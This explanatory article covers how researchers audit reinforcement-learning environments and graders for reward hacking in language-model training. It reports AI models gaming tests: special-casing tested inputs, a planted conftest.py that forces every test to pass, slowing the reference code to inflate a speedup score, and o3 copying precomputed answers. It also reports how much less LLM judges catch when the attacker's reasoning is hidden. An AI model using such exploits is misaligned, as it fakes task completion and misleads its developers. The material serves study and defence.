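# Inspecting reinforcement-learning environments, graders and rollouts when there is no finetuning dataset to read

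## Why reinforcement learning leaves no dataset to read

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Finetuning then adjusts the base model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it follows instructions, writes working code or declines dangerous requests.

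Developers finetune in two main ways. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a fixed set of example texts. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model tasks instead of example texts, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over what it does next. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at one task, including its reasoning, tool calls and final answer. An *environment* is a set of tasks together with the software, files and tools the policy works with and the code that scores its attempts. The *grader* is whatever turns a rollout into a number, called the *reward*.

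An investigator who wants to know what a model learned from supervised finetuning can read the example texts. Reinforcement learning leaves no such dataset, because the policy writes its own training data during the run and the grader's scores determine which of it is reinforced. Investigators instead inspect the environments, the graders and the rollouts. Much of what they look for is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

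### The dataset as a stand-in for the weights

Reading the training texts is an indirect way to study a finetuned model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the finetuned model's is more direct, but it produces millions or billions of small numbers, none of which individually stands for a word, a fact or a habit. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call such differences "not generally interpretable". They add that the finetuning dataset can give a sense of what changed, but that developers often do not publish it and it may be too large to work with.

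One of Goel and colleagues' test models shows why the finetuning texts are worth having. It answers like any assistant until a message opens with a code beginning 432, and then it brings basketball into its reply. Ordinary questioning would rarely reveal this, but someone reading the finetuning texts would see it right away. Goel and colleagues tried to get the same information from the weights by training an adapter, a small add-on that makes a finetuned model describe how it was changed. On 100 held-out models with a hidden topic, the adapter for Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 on a five-point scale, against 1.21 for simply asking the model. The same adapter scored 1.25 on models that had learned news stories, and adapters trained to name the secret code failed on all 100 test models. The method worked only on a kind of change the adapter had been trained to describe, and an investigator usually does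 not know the kind of change in advance.

Another approach compares the models' outputs instead of their weights. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the base and finetuned models over the same ordinary web text and count which tokens gain most in score. A model finetuned on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else. On models with deliberately injected biases, one pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases, which gives an auditor a head start. But the method suits changes that favour particular words, and a habit such as writing code that recognises its own tests may not do so.

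RL changes weights in a different pattern from SFT, but the pattern is hardly easier to interpret. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage and found that RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. The weights that RL does change are scattered across nearly every matrix in the network, so this sparsity does not point to a small place where one could find the learned behaviour. The changes are also almost full-rank, which means that a few directions cannot summarise them. Some of the sparsity arises because developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that the apparent sparsity largely disappears once the analysis allows for this, leaving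 a bias in where updates land that is consistent from run to run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that RL runs, unlike SFT runs, do not converge on shared principal directions. Both findings can be true if different runs move similar weights in different directions, but neither shows what behaviour a given weight change produces.

Tracking the model's internal features reveals more. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits a model's internal activations into many features, few of them active at once, which people can often name. Separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in an SAE trained on the model before RL has nothing to do with feature 500 in one trained on the model afterward. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this problem by training a single SAE on activations pooled from the base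 model and all its RL checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They mainly studied a model with 1.5 billion weights that learned mathematics over 600 steps, using 13 checkpoints and 12,288 features. A rollout earned reward only if the right number appeared inside a prescribed answer wrapper.

The change was small and gradual, and it was concentrated in about ten features in the late layers. The features that grew stronger fire on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Those that weakened fire on the things a problem is about, on units and on connecting prose. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the base model without any RL. Accuracy under the training rule rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the level of the RL model (17.5%), and the share of answers in the proper wrapper rose from 9.2% to 60.0%. Accuracy with the wrapper ignored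 rose far less, from 27.5% to 33.3%, and the RL model reached only 30.8%. So this short run mostly taught the model to put its answer in the wrapper that the grader required, which someone could have guessed by reading the reward rule before the run.

This finding has limits. A longer run of 2,000 steps also improved mathematical accuracy, from 30.0% to 40.8% with the wrapper ignored. The same formatting pattern appeared in models of 3 and 7 billion weights, but the causal tests there were inconclusive, and all of the training was on mathematics. In another run in the same paper, the policy cut its answers to training problems from 205 tokens to 9 and kept earning high reward by emitting a bare answer tag. This hack was plainest in the rollouts. The arithmetic features that Du and colleagues tracked stayed stable throughout, and answers to unseen problems kept their normal length.

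### One step of reinforcement learning

Two styles of RL dominate the training of language models, and they differ in the grader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a neural network called a reward model to predict those preferences. They then train the policy to score well with that model. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is a test suite or a rule that checks the answer. The name RLVR dates from the Tülu 3 project of late 2024.

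DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model, describes both rule-based graders and reward models. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, the grader ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large runs. It did use them for general helpfulness and harmlessness, but for the same reason it limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage.

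The algorithm behind that model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step starts with a task, q. The policy attempts it G times, and because each attempt involves random sampling, the rollouts o₁ to o_G differ. The grader gives each rollout a reward r. The algorithm then computes each rollout's *advantage*, its reward relative to the other attempts at the same task:

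Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / standard deviation of the G rewards

A rollout that beats its group's average gets a positive advantage and one that falls short gets a negative one. Finally the weights θ move. In the plain form that *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) gives for the gradient, with η for the size of the step, the update is:

θ ← θ + η · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ | q)

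Here π(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the policy assigns to the rollout, and the gradient ∇ log π(oᵢ | q) is the direction to move the weights to make that rollout more probable. The advantage sets the sign and size of the move. A real run averages over many tasks at once, clips how far one update may shift a token's probability, and penalizes the policy for straying from a reference model. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) points out that the clipping has no effect when every update uses freshly generated rollouts.

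Standard GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a rollout, which *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) aims to change. If a rollout reasons soundly for three pages and cheats in its last line, the update strengthens the cheating along with the sound reasoning.

### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose the task is to repair a function that returns wrong totals for some inputs. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The policy makes eight attempts, and two pass. One finds the faulty line and corrects it. The other leaves the fault in place and adds a special case that returns the expected total for the tested input.

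The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction that pass, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes. With p at 0.25 that comes to 0.433. Each passing rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each of the six failures has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G gets +1.62 and −0.54, and nothing else changes.)

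The honest repair and the special case get the same reward and the same advantage, so the update pushes the policy towards both, and nobody can use the record of rewards to tell them apart. The record also hides differences between the six failures. One may have located the right line and mistyped the correction, but it gets the same −0.58 as an attempt that did nothing. Changing the advantage formula does not help, because the reward lacks the information. For example, Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), leaves out the division by the standard deviation, but it still gives both passing rollouts the same advantage, +0.75. A grader error of this kind therefore passes straight into training, and finding it requires reading the two patches or the test that accepted both.

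When all eight attempts at a task fail, or all eight succeed, and so earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. Each reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is zero, and implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Some methods discard some of these groups beforehand. DAPO, another GRPO variant, filters out tasks on which no rollout succeeds. The list of tasks an inspector reads can therefore include more than the policy learned from, because tasks it always failed or always passed had no effect on it.

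The example also shows that a rollout has no fixed weight. The special-casing patch's advantage rises to +2.65 if it is the only one of the eight to pass, and drops to +0.38 if it is one of seven that pass, even though its text and reward are the same in both cases. Its advantage depends on how the other attempts fared, which depends on how good the policy was at that moment.

### Rollouts weighted by advantage

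*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and RL as versions of a single formula, in which the update is an average of ∇ log π over a set of texts, with each text's term multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the texts come from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO the texts are sampled from the current policy and the coefficient is computed from the rewards. RL's closest equivalent to a finetuning dataset is therefore the full set of rollouts from the run, each weighted by its advantage.

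One can save that set and read it afterwards, and much RL inspection consists of doing this. But the set is a poor substitute for an SFT dataset, most obviously because of its size. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model that learned by RL alone, trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That makes about 5.3 million rollouts, drawn from roughly 208,000 distinct questions. A single rollout could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536.

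The set of rollouts also depends on its own history. The policy that writes the rollouts at step 301 comes from the update at step 300, which used rollouts from the policy that step 299 produced, and so on back to the start. Removing one task from an RL run may therefore change every rollout after that task's first appearance, whereas removing one text from an SFT dataset leaves the others unchanged. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the data sampled early in a run differ little from what the starting model would write, and the gap widens later. A sample of early rollouts is thus a weak guide to late ones. The grader can change too. In one scheme tested in the same paper, the reward model is retrained on the policy's newer outputs as the run goes on.

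(Runs are seldom *on-policy*, or trained only on what the current version of the model has just produced, in the strictest sense. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so that the last batch came from a policy 15 updates old. The dependence on earlier updates is the same, with a short lag.)

A subtler difficulty is that RL rollouts tend to look ordinary. SFT texts often come from a source other than the model, and whatever is unfamiliar in them hints at what the model will learn. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained one model on the same mathematics questions with SFT, using solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and with GRPO, using the model's own solutions. The SFT model's output probabilities moved far from the original model's early in training, while the GRPO model's moved slowly and much less. As Rajani and colleagues note,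 part of that gap comes from the learning rate, which was about fifty times higher for SFT. A smaller shift under GRPO is still what one would expect, because the policy already gave each of its own rollouts some probability before any update favoured it.

In such cases, RL mostly changes how often something happens. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a base model got wrong on its single most likely answer and that the RL-trained model got right. Given 64 tries at each, the base model solved all 29. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) summarizes earlier research as suggesting that finetuning in general mainly modulates existing capabilities. One rollout shows a reader something the policy can do, but finding out whether training has made it common requires examining thousands of rollouts and their advantages over time.

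Most of the rollouts may also be negative examples. In the eight-attempt group, the update pushed the policy away from six of the eight texts. Anyone who read the saved rollouts like an SFT dataset would mistake those six for examples of what the model learned to write.

### What exists before the run and what exists after it

Some of the material is available before training starts, when faults are still easy to fix. The rest is generated during the run.

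| Object | When it exists | What an inspector can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompts and reference solutions (the known correct answers) | Before the run | Read them; check that the task is solvable and the answer right |
| Environment code, files and tools | Before the run | Read the code, run it, try to cheat it |
| Grader: tests, rules, a reward model, or a language model prompted to judge | Before the run, though it may change during it | Score outputs of known quality and compare |
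| Rollouts | From the first step on | Read, search and classify them |
| Rewards and advantages | From the first step on | Plot them; look for sudden jumps |
| Checkpoints | At intervals during the run | Sample new outputs; examine internal features |

RLHF is a partial exception, since its reward model has a training set that a person can read. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses and its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. A reader can see from this data what the reward models had a chance to learn, but the policy's behaviour also depends on a further training process, in which the reward models grade its responses.

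The material in the lower half of the table survives only if the training software writes it to disk. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, a documentation page for the company's RL library, lists the files a run leaves behind. One holds summary numbers for each iteration, such as mean reward and entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's output is). Others hold the configuration, the checkpoint locations, and any code changes that were uncommitted when training began. Each rollout has an entry with its reward, its number within its group and figures for each step, which is enough to recalculate its advantage. A separate file for each iteration contains transcripts with prompts, responses, grading details and a breakdown of the reward.

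An honest repair and a special-cased test would look different in the transcripts, but by default the library writes full transcripts for only four groups per iteration. On a step the size of DeepSeek's, with 32 groups of 16 rollouts, it would save the text of 64 rollouts and only the rewards and turn-level statistics for the other 448. A developer can raise the limit with the `num_groups_to_log` setting, but has to do so before the run.

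## Testing an environment by attacking it before training

Before training, an investigator can write a solution that special-cases a task's tests and run it to see whether it passes, whereas transcripts reveal special-casing only after the policy has done it. Language models now do most of this testing, with an attacker model trying to pass each task's tests without doing the task.

An *exploit* is an output that the grader accepts even though it does not do the task, and a task is *hackable* if a named attacker finds at least one exploit. It is easy to confirm that an output passes the tests, but harder to show that it is wrong. For coding tasks, the usual standard is the reference solution, or gold patch, which is the fix that the project's own developers adopted.

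### An attack on 49 coding tasks

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. Each task has the bug report, a snapshot of the code, and tests, some of which fail until someone fixes the bug. RL environments for coding use the same format. Rajan took the first 50 tasks, which come from the astronomy library astropy and the web framework Django, and dropped one because its reference fix (the "gold patch") failed in the test setup.

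The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labelled as the correct fix that the exploit had to differ from. It proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each. Rajan took every patch rated at least 7 out of 10, ran it in the task's container (an isolated copy of the project with the right software versions), and scored it with the benchmark's own code.

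Each patch that passed then went through two comparisons with the gold patch. First, a script discarded any patch whose changed lines matched the gold patch's, ignoring whitespace and comments and treating `return None` and `return` as the same. Second, Claude Opus 5.5 read the issue, the gold patch and the unlabelled candidates, wrote a probe script to call the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and noted which of those inputs the issue describes. Rajan ran the probe script twice on the gold patch, to discard inputs whose results vary by chance, and once on each candidate. A candidate counted as an exploit if its result differed from the gold patch's on any remaining input.

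Sonnet 4 produced 127 patches for $1.43 in API fees, and 25 of them, across 14 tasks, passed. Five of the 25 were textual copies of the gold patch. Of the other 20, two behaved the same as the gold patch on every probe, and 18 behaved differently on at least one. Those 18 patches covered 11 of the 49 tasks, so 22.4% of the tasks were counted as hackable.

Some of the exploits are blatant. To fix one astropy issue, the library must stop converting a certain kind of array automatically. The exploit stops the conversion only when one of two test functions is in the list of running functions, so real users still get the old behaviour. In a Django issue, Django was turning `memoryview` objects, which hold raw binary data, into the wrong bytes. The exploit returns the word "memoryview" for any such object, which is the value the test checks for. Another Django patch passes security settings to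 the database only when the file names exactly match those in the test.

### Exploits that turn out to be the correct fix

The first version of Rajan's audit lacked the comparison with the gold patch and reported 14 hackable tasks, or 28.6%. On three of those 14, the attacker had actually fixed the bug, even though the prompt showed it most or all of the fix and told it to avoid that fix.

Passing patches match the gold patch far more often when the attacker cannot see what to avoid. Rajan ran a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the gold patch and three times without it. With the excerpt, 6 of 141 passing patches matched the gold patch, compared with 28 of 91 without it. The attacker labelled one of those 28 "minimal true fix". When a bug needs a two-line repair, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often that repair.

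Memory may also contribute. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 reproducing the fix for one of Rajan's 49 tasks from a fragment of the issue, and Claude Opus 4.5 recalling the exact lines removed by the fix for another. Neither model was Rajan's attacker, but the tasks and their solutions have been public for years.

Outside code repair too, models told to cheat sometimes solve the task honestly. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to cheat on 1,860 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server or training a small model. In the final round, 4,848 attempts passed, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to classify each attempt) marked a quarter of them as legitimate solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of the solutions marked as legitimate,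 nearly half of its passing attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 38. Counting every pass as a hack would have overstated how exploitable the tests were, especially when the attacking model was good at the tasks.

### What a hackability rate measures

The rates for the same 49 tasks differ greatly across Rajan's three settings. The Sonnet 5.5 rows list the three runs separately, with the average in brackets.

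| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 32, 33, 31 | 28, 29, 28 (57.8%) | 12, 11, 9 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch withheld | 22, 28, 22 | 14, 18, 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7, 3 (10.2%) |

The tests are identical in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and it means little unless the auditor names the attacker. A single run also misses some hackable tasks. Each of the three runs of Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt found 28 or 29, but together they found 35.

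Withholding the gold patch puts the attacker in a position closer to that of a policy in training, which never sees the patch. But the 32.0% figure does not predict what a policy would do. Rajan's attackers could read the tests, which a policy usually cannot, but a policy makes many attempts at each task and earns reward for any exploit it happens to find.

The rate also depends on which part of the environment is attacked. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, passed almost every task in SWE-bench Verified without solving any, by attacking the scoring software. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores, look for eight classes of flaw, and build an exploit that uses only information and actions available to an ordinary test-taker. For SWE-bench Verified, the exploit is a nine-line file called `conftest.py`.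 The test runner automatically loads any file with that name. The benchmark restores only the files that its own tests came with, so the planted file stays in place and changes every test result to a pass. None of Sonnet 4's 25 passing patches used this method.

Wang and colleagues tried BenchJack on ten benchmarks. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them and listed 219 flaws. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor guide to how exploitable a benchmark is, because one flaw shared by every task can matter more than a hundred flaws that each affect one task.

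Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, was among the nine. Bercovich and colleagues confirmed hacks on about 16% of its tasks and on 331 of their 1,860 tasks overall. Their attackers mostly exploited individual tasks. The largest category of hack, with 2,243 attempts, was code that passes the tests but implements no real logic. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes one task from the same collection that asks for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. One attacker replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. Others built empty software packages with the right names or started a dummy process that looked like the display server, so blocking any one of these hacks leaves the other two open.

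The LLM judge identified these terminal hacks. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 environments in which it had confirmed a hack and found no errors. But a judge can rely on the attacker's own commentary. In a separate test, Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score attempts for suspiciousness. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, it caught 82% of hacks when the attacker's reasoning was included and 44% when it was given only the commands and their output.

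Attackers also find more kinds of exploit when they can read the grader's code. On a KernelBench task, where the agent writes a fast program for a graphics chip, the grader divides the reference program's running time by the agent's. An attacker that could read the grader worked out that slowing the reference down would also raise its score, so it made the reference do pointless calculations and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Zhong and colleagues saw attackers with access to the grader do this twice, and never in 49 attempts by attackers without access.

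Checking whether models in general score higher on the tasks an audit flags is a quicker but unreliable way to validate the audit. Rajan tried this with 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 tasks in its first run, and models passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But the gap was nearly the same, 27.1 points, for all the tasks Sonnet 5.5 had passed, whether honestly or by hacking, so most of the effect came from some tasks being easier to pass. With the three attacker runs pooled, loose tests had a modest additional effect (p = 0.014), but it was too weak to tell a good audit from a bad one.

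### Different from the reference, or wrong

One of Rajan's 11 hackable tasks concerns a Django function that ignores an empty list of fields. The passing patch handles an empty list, as the issue asks, while the gold patch handles any empty collection. Under the audit's criteria, the passing patch is an exploit, but a reviewer might reasonably call it a narrow but acceptable fix. When Rajan read the differing patches and kept only clear hacks, the rate for Sonnet 4 fell from 22.4% to 16.3%. Nobody has read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the stricter last column of the table is safer to quote for claims about wrong code.

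Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, give a precise account of the difficulty. Let T be the behaviours that the tests check, P those that the task description requires, and G those of the reference solution. In a well-made task,

T ⊆ P ⊆ G

The tests check part of what the task requires, and the reference solution does everything required plus some things its author happened to choose. A patch that passes the tests can still be wrong if it misses a requirement they don't check. It can also differ from the reference without being wrong, if it differs only in the author's optional choices. Comparing a patch with the reference doesn't distinguish these two cases. Yao and colleagues note that in an earlier study that made this comparison, people could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they reviewed as incorrect.

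Their own tool therefore derives each new test from the task description and uses the reference solution only to check the test. A patch fails the audit if it fails a test that the reference passes and a reviewing model agrees that the description requires the tested behaviour. On five coding benchmarks, this procedure rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of the 4,487 attempts that had passed the official tests.

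Even so, it is unclear how many passing patches are wrong. Rajan reports that Yao and colleagues' tool rejects 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, a recent benchmark designed to avoid weak tests. Rajan probed 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard and found that 542, or 40%, differ from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models reviewing the cases independently both called 47 of them wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344. Rajan treats 0.9% as a lower bound because the review left some of the 47 undecided. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but 40% is close to 43.5%, so much of their disagreement probably comes from how results are judged after the patches are run.

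### Wrong patches among rewarded rollouts

Attacks show what the tests would allow, while saved rollouts that passed show what they did allow. Rajan applied the same probes to a public collection of passing rollouts from SWE-smith, a project that makes coding tasks by inserting bugs into working software. The project released 5,016 rollouts, keeping only those whose final patch passed the task's tests, and used them for supervised finetuning of a model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The test results determined which attempts the model would learn from, much as a reward of 0 or 1 does, although they were never used to compute an advantage.

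Rajan could recover 3,973 of the patches. Of these, 280 matched the original code and 3,693 did not. Running one differing patch per task in 12 software projects gave 873 usable results:

- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) differed on a case that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, in the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed the 169.

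Opus 5.5 called 60 of the 169 wrong, 91 harmless (mostly differences in ordering, formatting or random draws) and 18 unclear. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called 32 others wrong. The wrong-fix rate is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. Every wrong-fix verdict came from a model in the same family as the probe writer, so the reviewers and the probe writer may share blind spots.

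Several of the 60 are plainly hacks. One skips the data path that the test examines. Another detects the test's random seeds from their first outputs and looks up the answers in a table it wrote. Others look more like ordinary mistakes, such as a registry that loads only 400 of the 589 text-highlighting modules it should. Both kinds passed the tests, and the finetuned model learned to imitate both.

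In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. A language model had written those issue texts, and they did not quite match the code. In these cases the reference falls short of P, which violates Yao and colleagues' assumption that P lies inside G. Comparing a patch with the reference can therefore count a correct patch as different.

Two other collections had lower rates. In R2E-Gym, another public training set, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a case from the issue, and the first reviewer called 5.4% wrong. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the rate was 2.3%, or 9 of 384. Two of those nine came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work that developers had bundled into the same change, so a patch that ignored the issue earned full reward.

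### Repairing the tests

A language model can write stricter tests to fix a loose grader, but those tests can reject correct solutions. Rajan had a model write new tests for 11 tasks, 8 of them truly hackable. A useful new test must pass on the gold patch, which is the correct fix, and fail on the exploit. Of the 111 tests the model wrote, 105 gave a clear result on the gold patch, and 65 of those (61.9%) failed. Adding those 65 tests to the environment would have withheld reward from the correct fix. In another run of the same procedure, one test required Django's `escape()` function to decode HTML symbols, when its purpose is to encode them.

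An LLM judge missed many such errors. In a run without the check against the gold patch, it reported that the new tests blocked every real exploit on 7 of the 8 hackable tasks. Rajan ran the tests and could confirm this for one of the seven. Over four runs, running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked an exploit, and 31 of those claims were right.

Rajan's own software also failed twice without raising an error. One script read exploits from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits it targeted were not the ones Rajan had verified. Another script applied whatever parts of a patch fit and ran the tests anyway. The method worked much better once Rajan required every repair to pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch. A second pass over SWE-smith's rollouts had raised the number of confirmed wrong fixes to 324, and 290 of them now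 have a test that meets this requirement.

A new test that accepts the gold patch can still reject other correct solutions. Zhong and colleagues guard against this with three models. A "hacker" finds an exploit, a "fixer" changes the grader to block it, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the change is rejected. On KernelBench they saved money by running the reference solution instead of a solver, and the fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code that the reference did not use. The repaired KernelBench grader still cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where tests differ from task to task, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

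*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a later version of the loop, which adds a judge between the hacker and the fixer to stop honest solutions from reaching the fixer labelled as exploits.

Changing the tests cannot fix some flaws. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark against BenchJack's exploit and then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the old exploits stopped working, but BenchJack soon found new ones on most of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In these environments the agent's work and the grader share a process or a container, so the agent can always tamper with something the grader trusts. On four benchmarks with better separation, the share of exploitable tasks was below 10% after three rounds, and on two of them it was zero.

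*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how separating the agent from the grader affects cheating when nobody asks the agent to cheat. Thirteen models did multi-step tasks such as searching logs or speeding up a program. In the baseline version, grading scripts and metadata were in the same workspace as the task files, as they are in many public benchmarks. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, it came across a file of precomputed answers and copied them. Across all models and tasks, 6.5% of runs contained an exploit.

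Thaman then moved the grader outside the agent's sandbox and made it reject malformed output, removed metadata from the workspace, added random markers to intermediate files, and required proof that the agent had completed each step. Together, these four changes reduced the exploit rate to 0.8%. Moving the grader had the largest effect on its own, reducing the rate to 3.8%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, which suggests that the models could generally do the work when no shortcut was available. With the log metadata gone, o3 solved its task without cheating.

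The experiment tested finished models, with ten instances per task family for each model. A policy under training has far longer to search for any remaining exploits. In the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by RL from the same base model, exploited 13.9%. This gives some reason for concern, although the two models also differ in the rest of their later training.

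### Corrupting a correct answer

Attacking a grader can fail to reveal that it is too lenient, because attackers look for shortcuts and a lenient grader may not offer one. This matters most for tasks with numerical answers, where the grader has to allow some margin of error. Rajan examined Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An agent had an hour per task and instructions to study the grader and try at least three kinds of attack. It finished on 61 tasks and hacked none of them.

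Rajan then used a method called grader mutation, which starts with the reference's correct output, damages it, and submits it to the real grader. The damage included rescaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting off the end, and replacing values with NaN ("not a number"). Because each change has a known form, no language model has to generate the wrong answers.

Rajan submitted 780 corrupted outputs across 40 tasks. On 35 tasks, the grader accepted no outputs that were clearly wrong beyond its stated precision. On four, it accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond that precision. On the remaining task, the grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so an answer whose key locations were all NaN earned full reward. The attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks without finding an exploit.

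Rajan repaired four of the five graders. The fifth accepts a map of magnetic susceptibility with every value multiplied by 1.34. Only a specialist can judge whether that is too lenient, because sound methods for this problem also underestimate the true values to some degree.

### Tests that reject correct work

None of these attacks can reveal a test that rejects a correct solution. During RL, such a test would push the policy away from correct patches as well as incorrect ones.

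OpenAI looked for this fault in SWE-bench Verified in an audit published in February 2026. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentions. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that names the function differently crashes before testing begins. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those described. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics function, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three bugs.

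OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Tests like these also favour models that have memorised the original code. GPT-5.2 solved one task that required an unstated parameter, `edit_only`, after its reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name in about the right version.

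OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and that two separate reviews followed. Investigator agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers picked this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review picked it for 4.1%.

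The benchmark's maintainers have since spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, once without access to the tests and once with access, and found 23 still hackable. In one exploit, a program meant to rewrite database queries consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

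## How a grader's mistakes become learned behaviour

When a grader accepts wrong work, the effect on training depends on which responses it misgrades and how often the policy already produces them. The policy does not always learn to produce the wrong work.

### Random errors

Suppose a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. If a fraction C of the policy's answers are correct, the right answers contribute (1 − b)C to the mean reward and the wrong ones contribute a(1 − C). Together:

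mean reward = a + (1 − a − b) × C

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a right one earns 0.8. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant a drops out and only the gap, 1 − a − b = 0.7, matters. Training still pushes the policy towards right answers, but less strongly than with a perfect grader, which would have a gap of 1. The push disappears when a + b reaches 1, and beyond that it favours wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) identifies 1 − a − b as the Youden index, a standard measure of how well a diagnostic test separates two groups.

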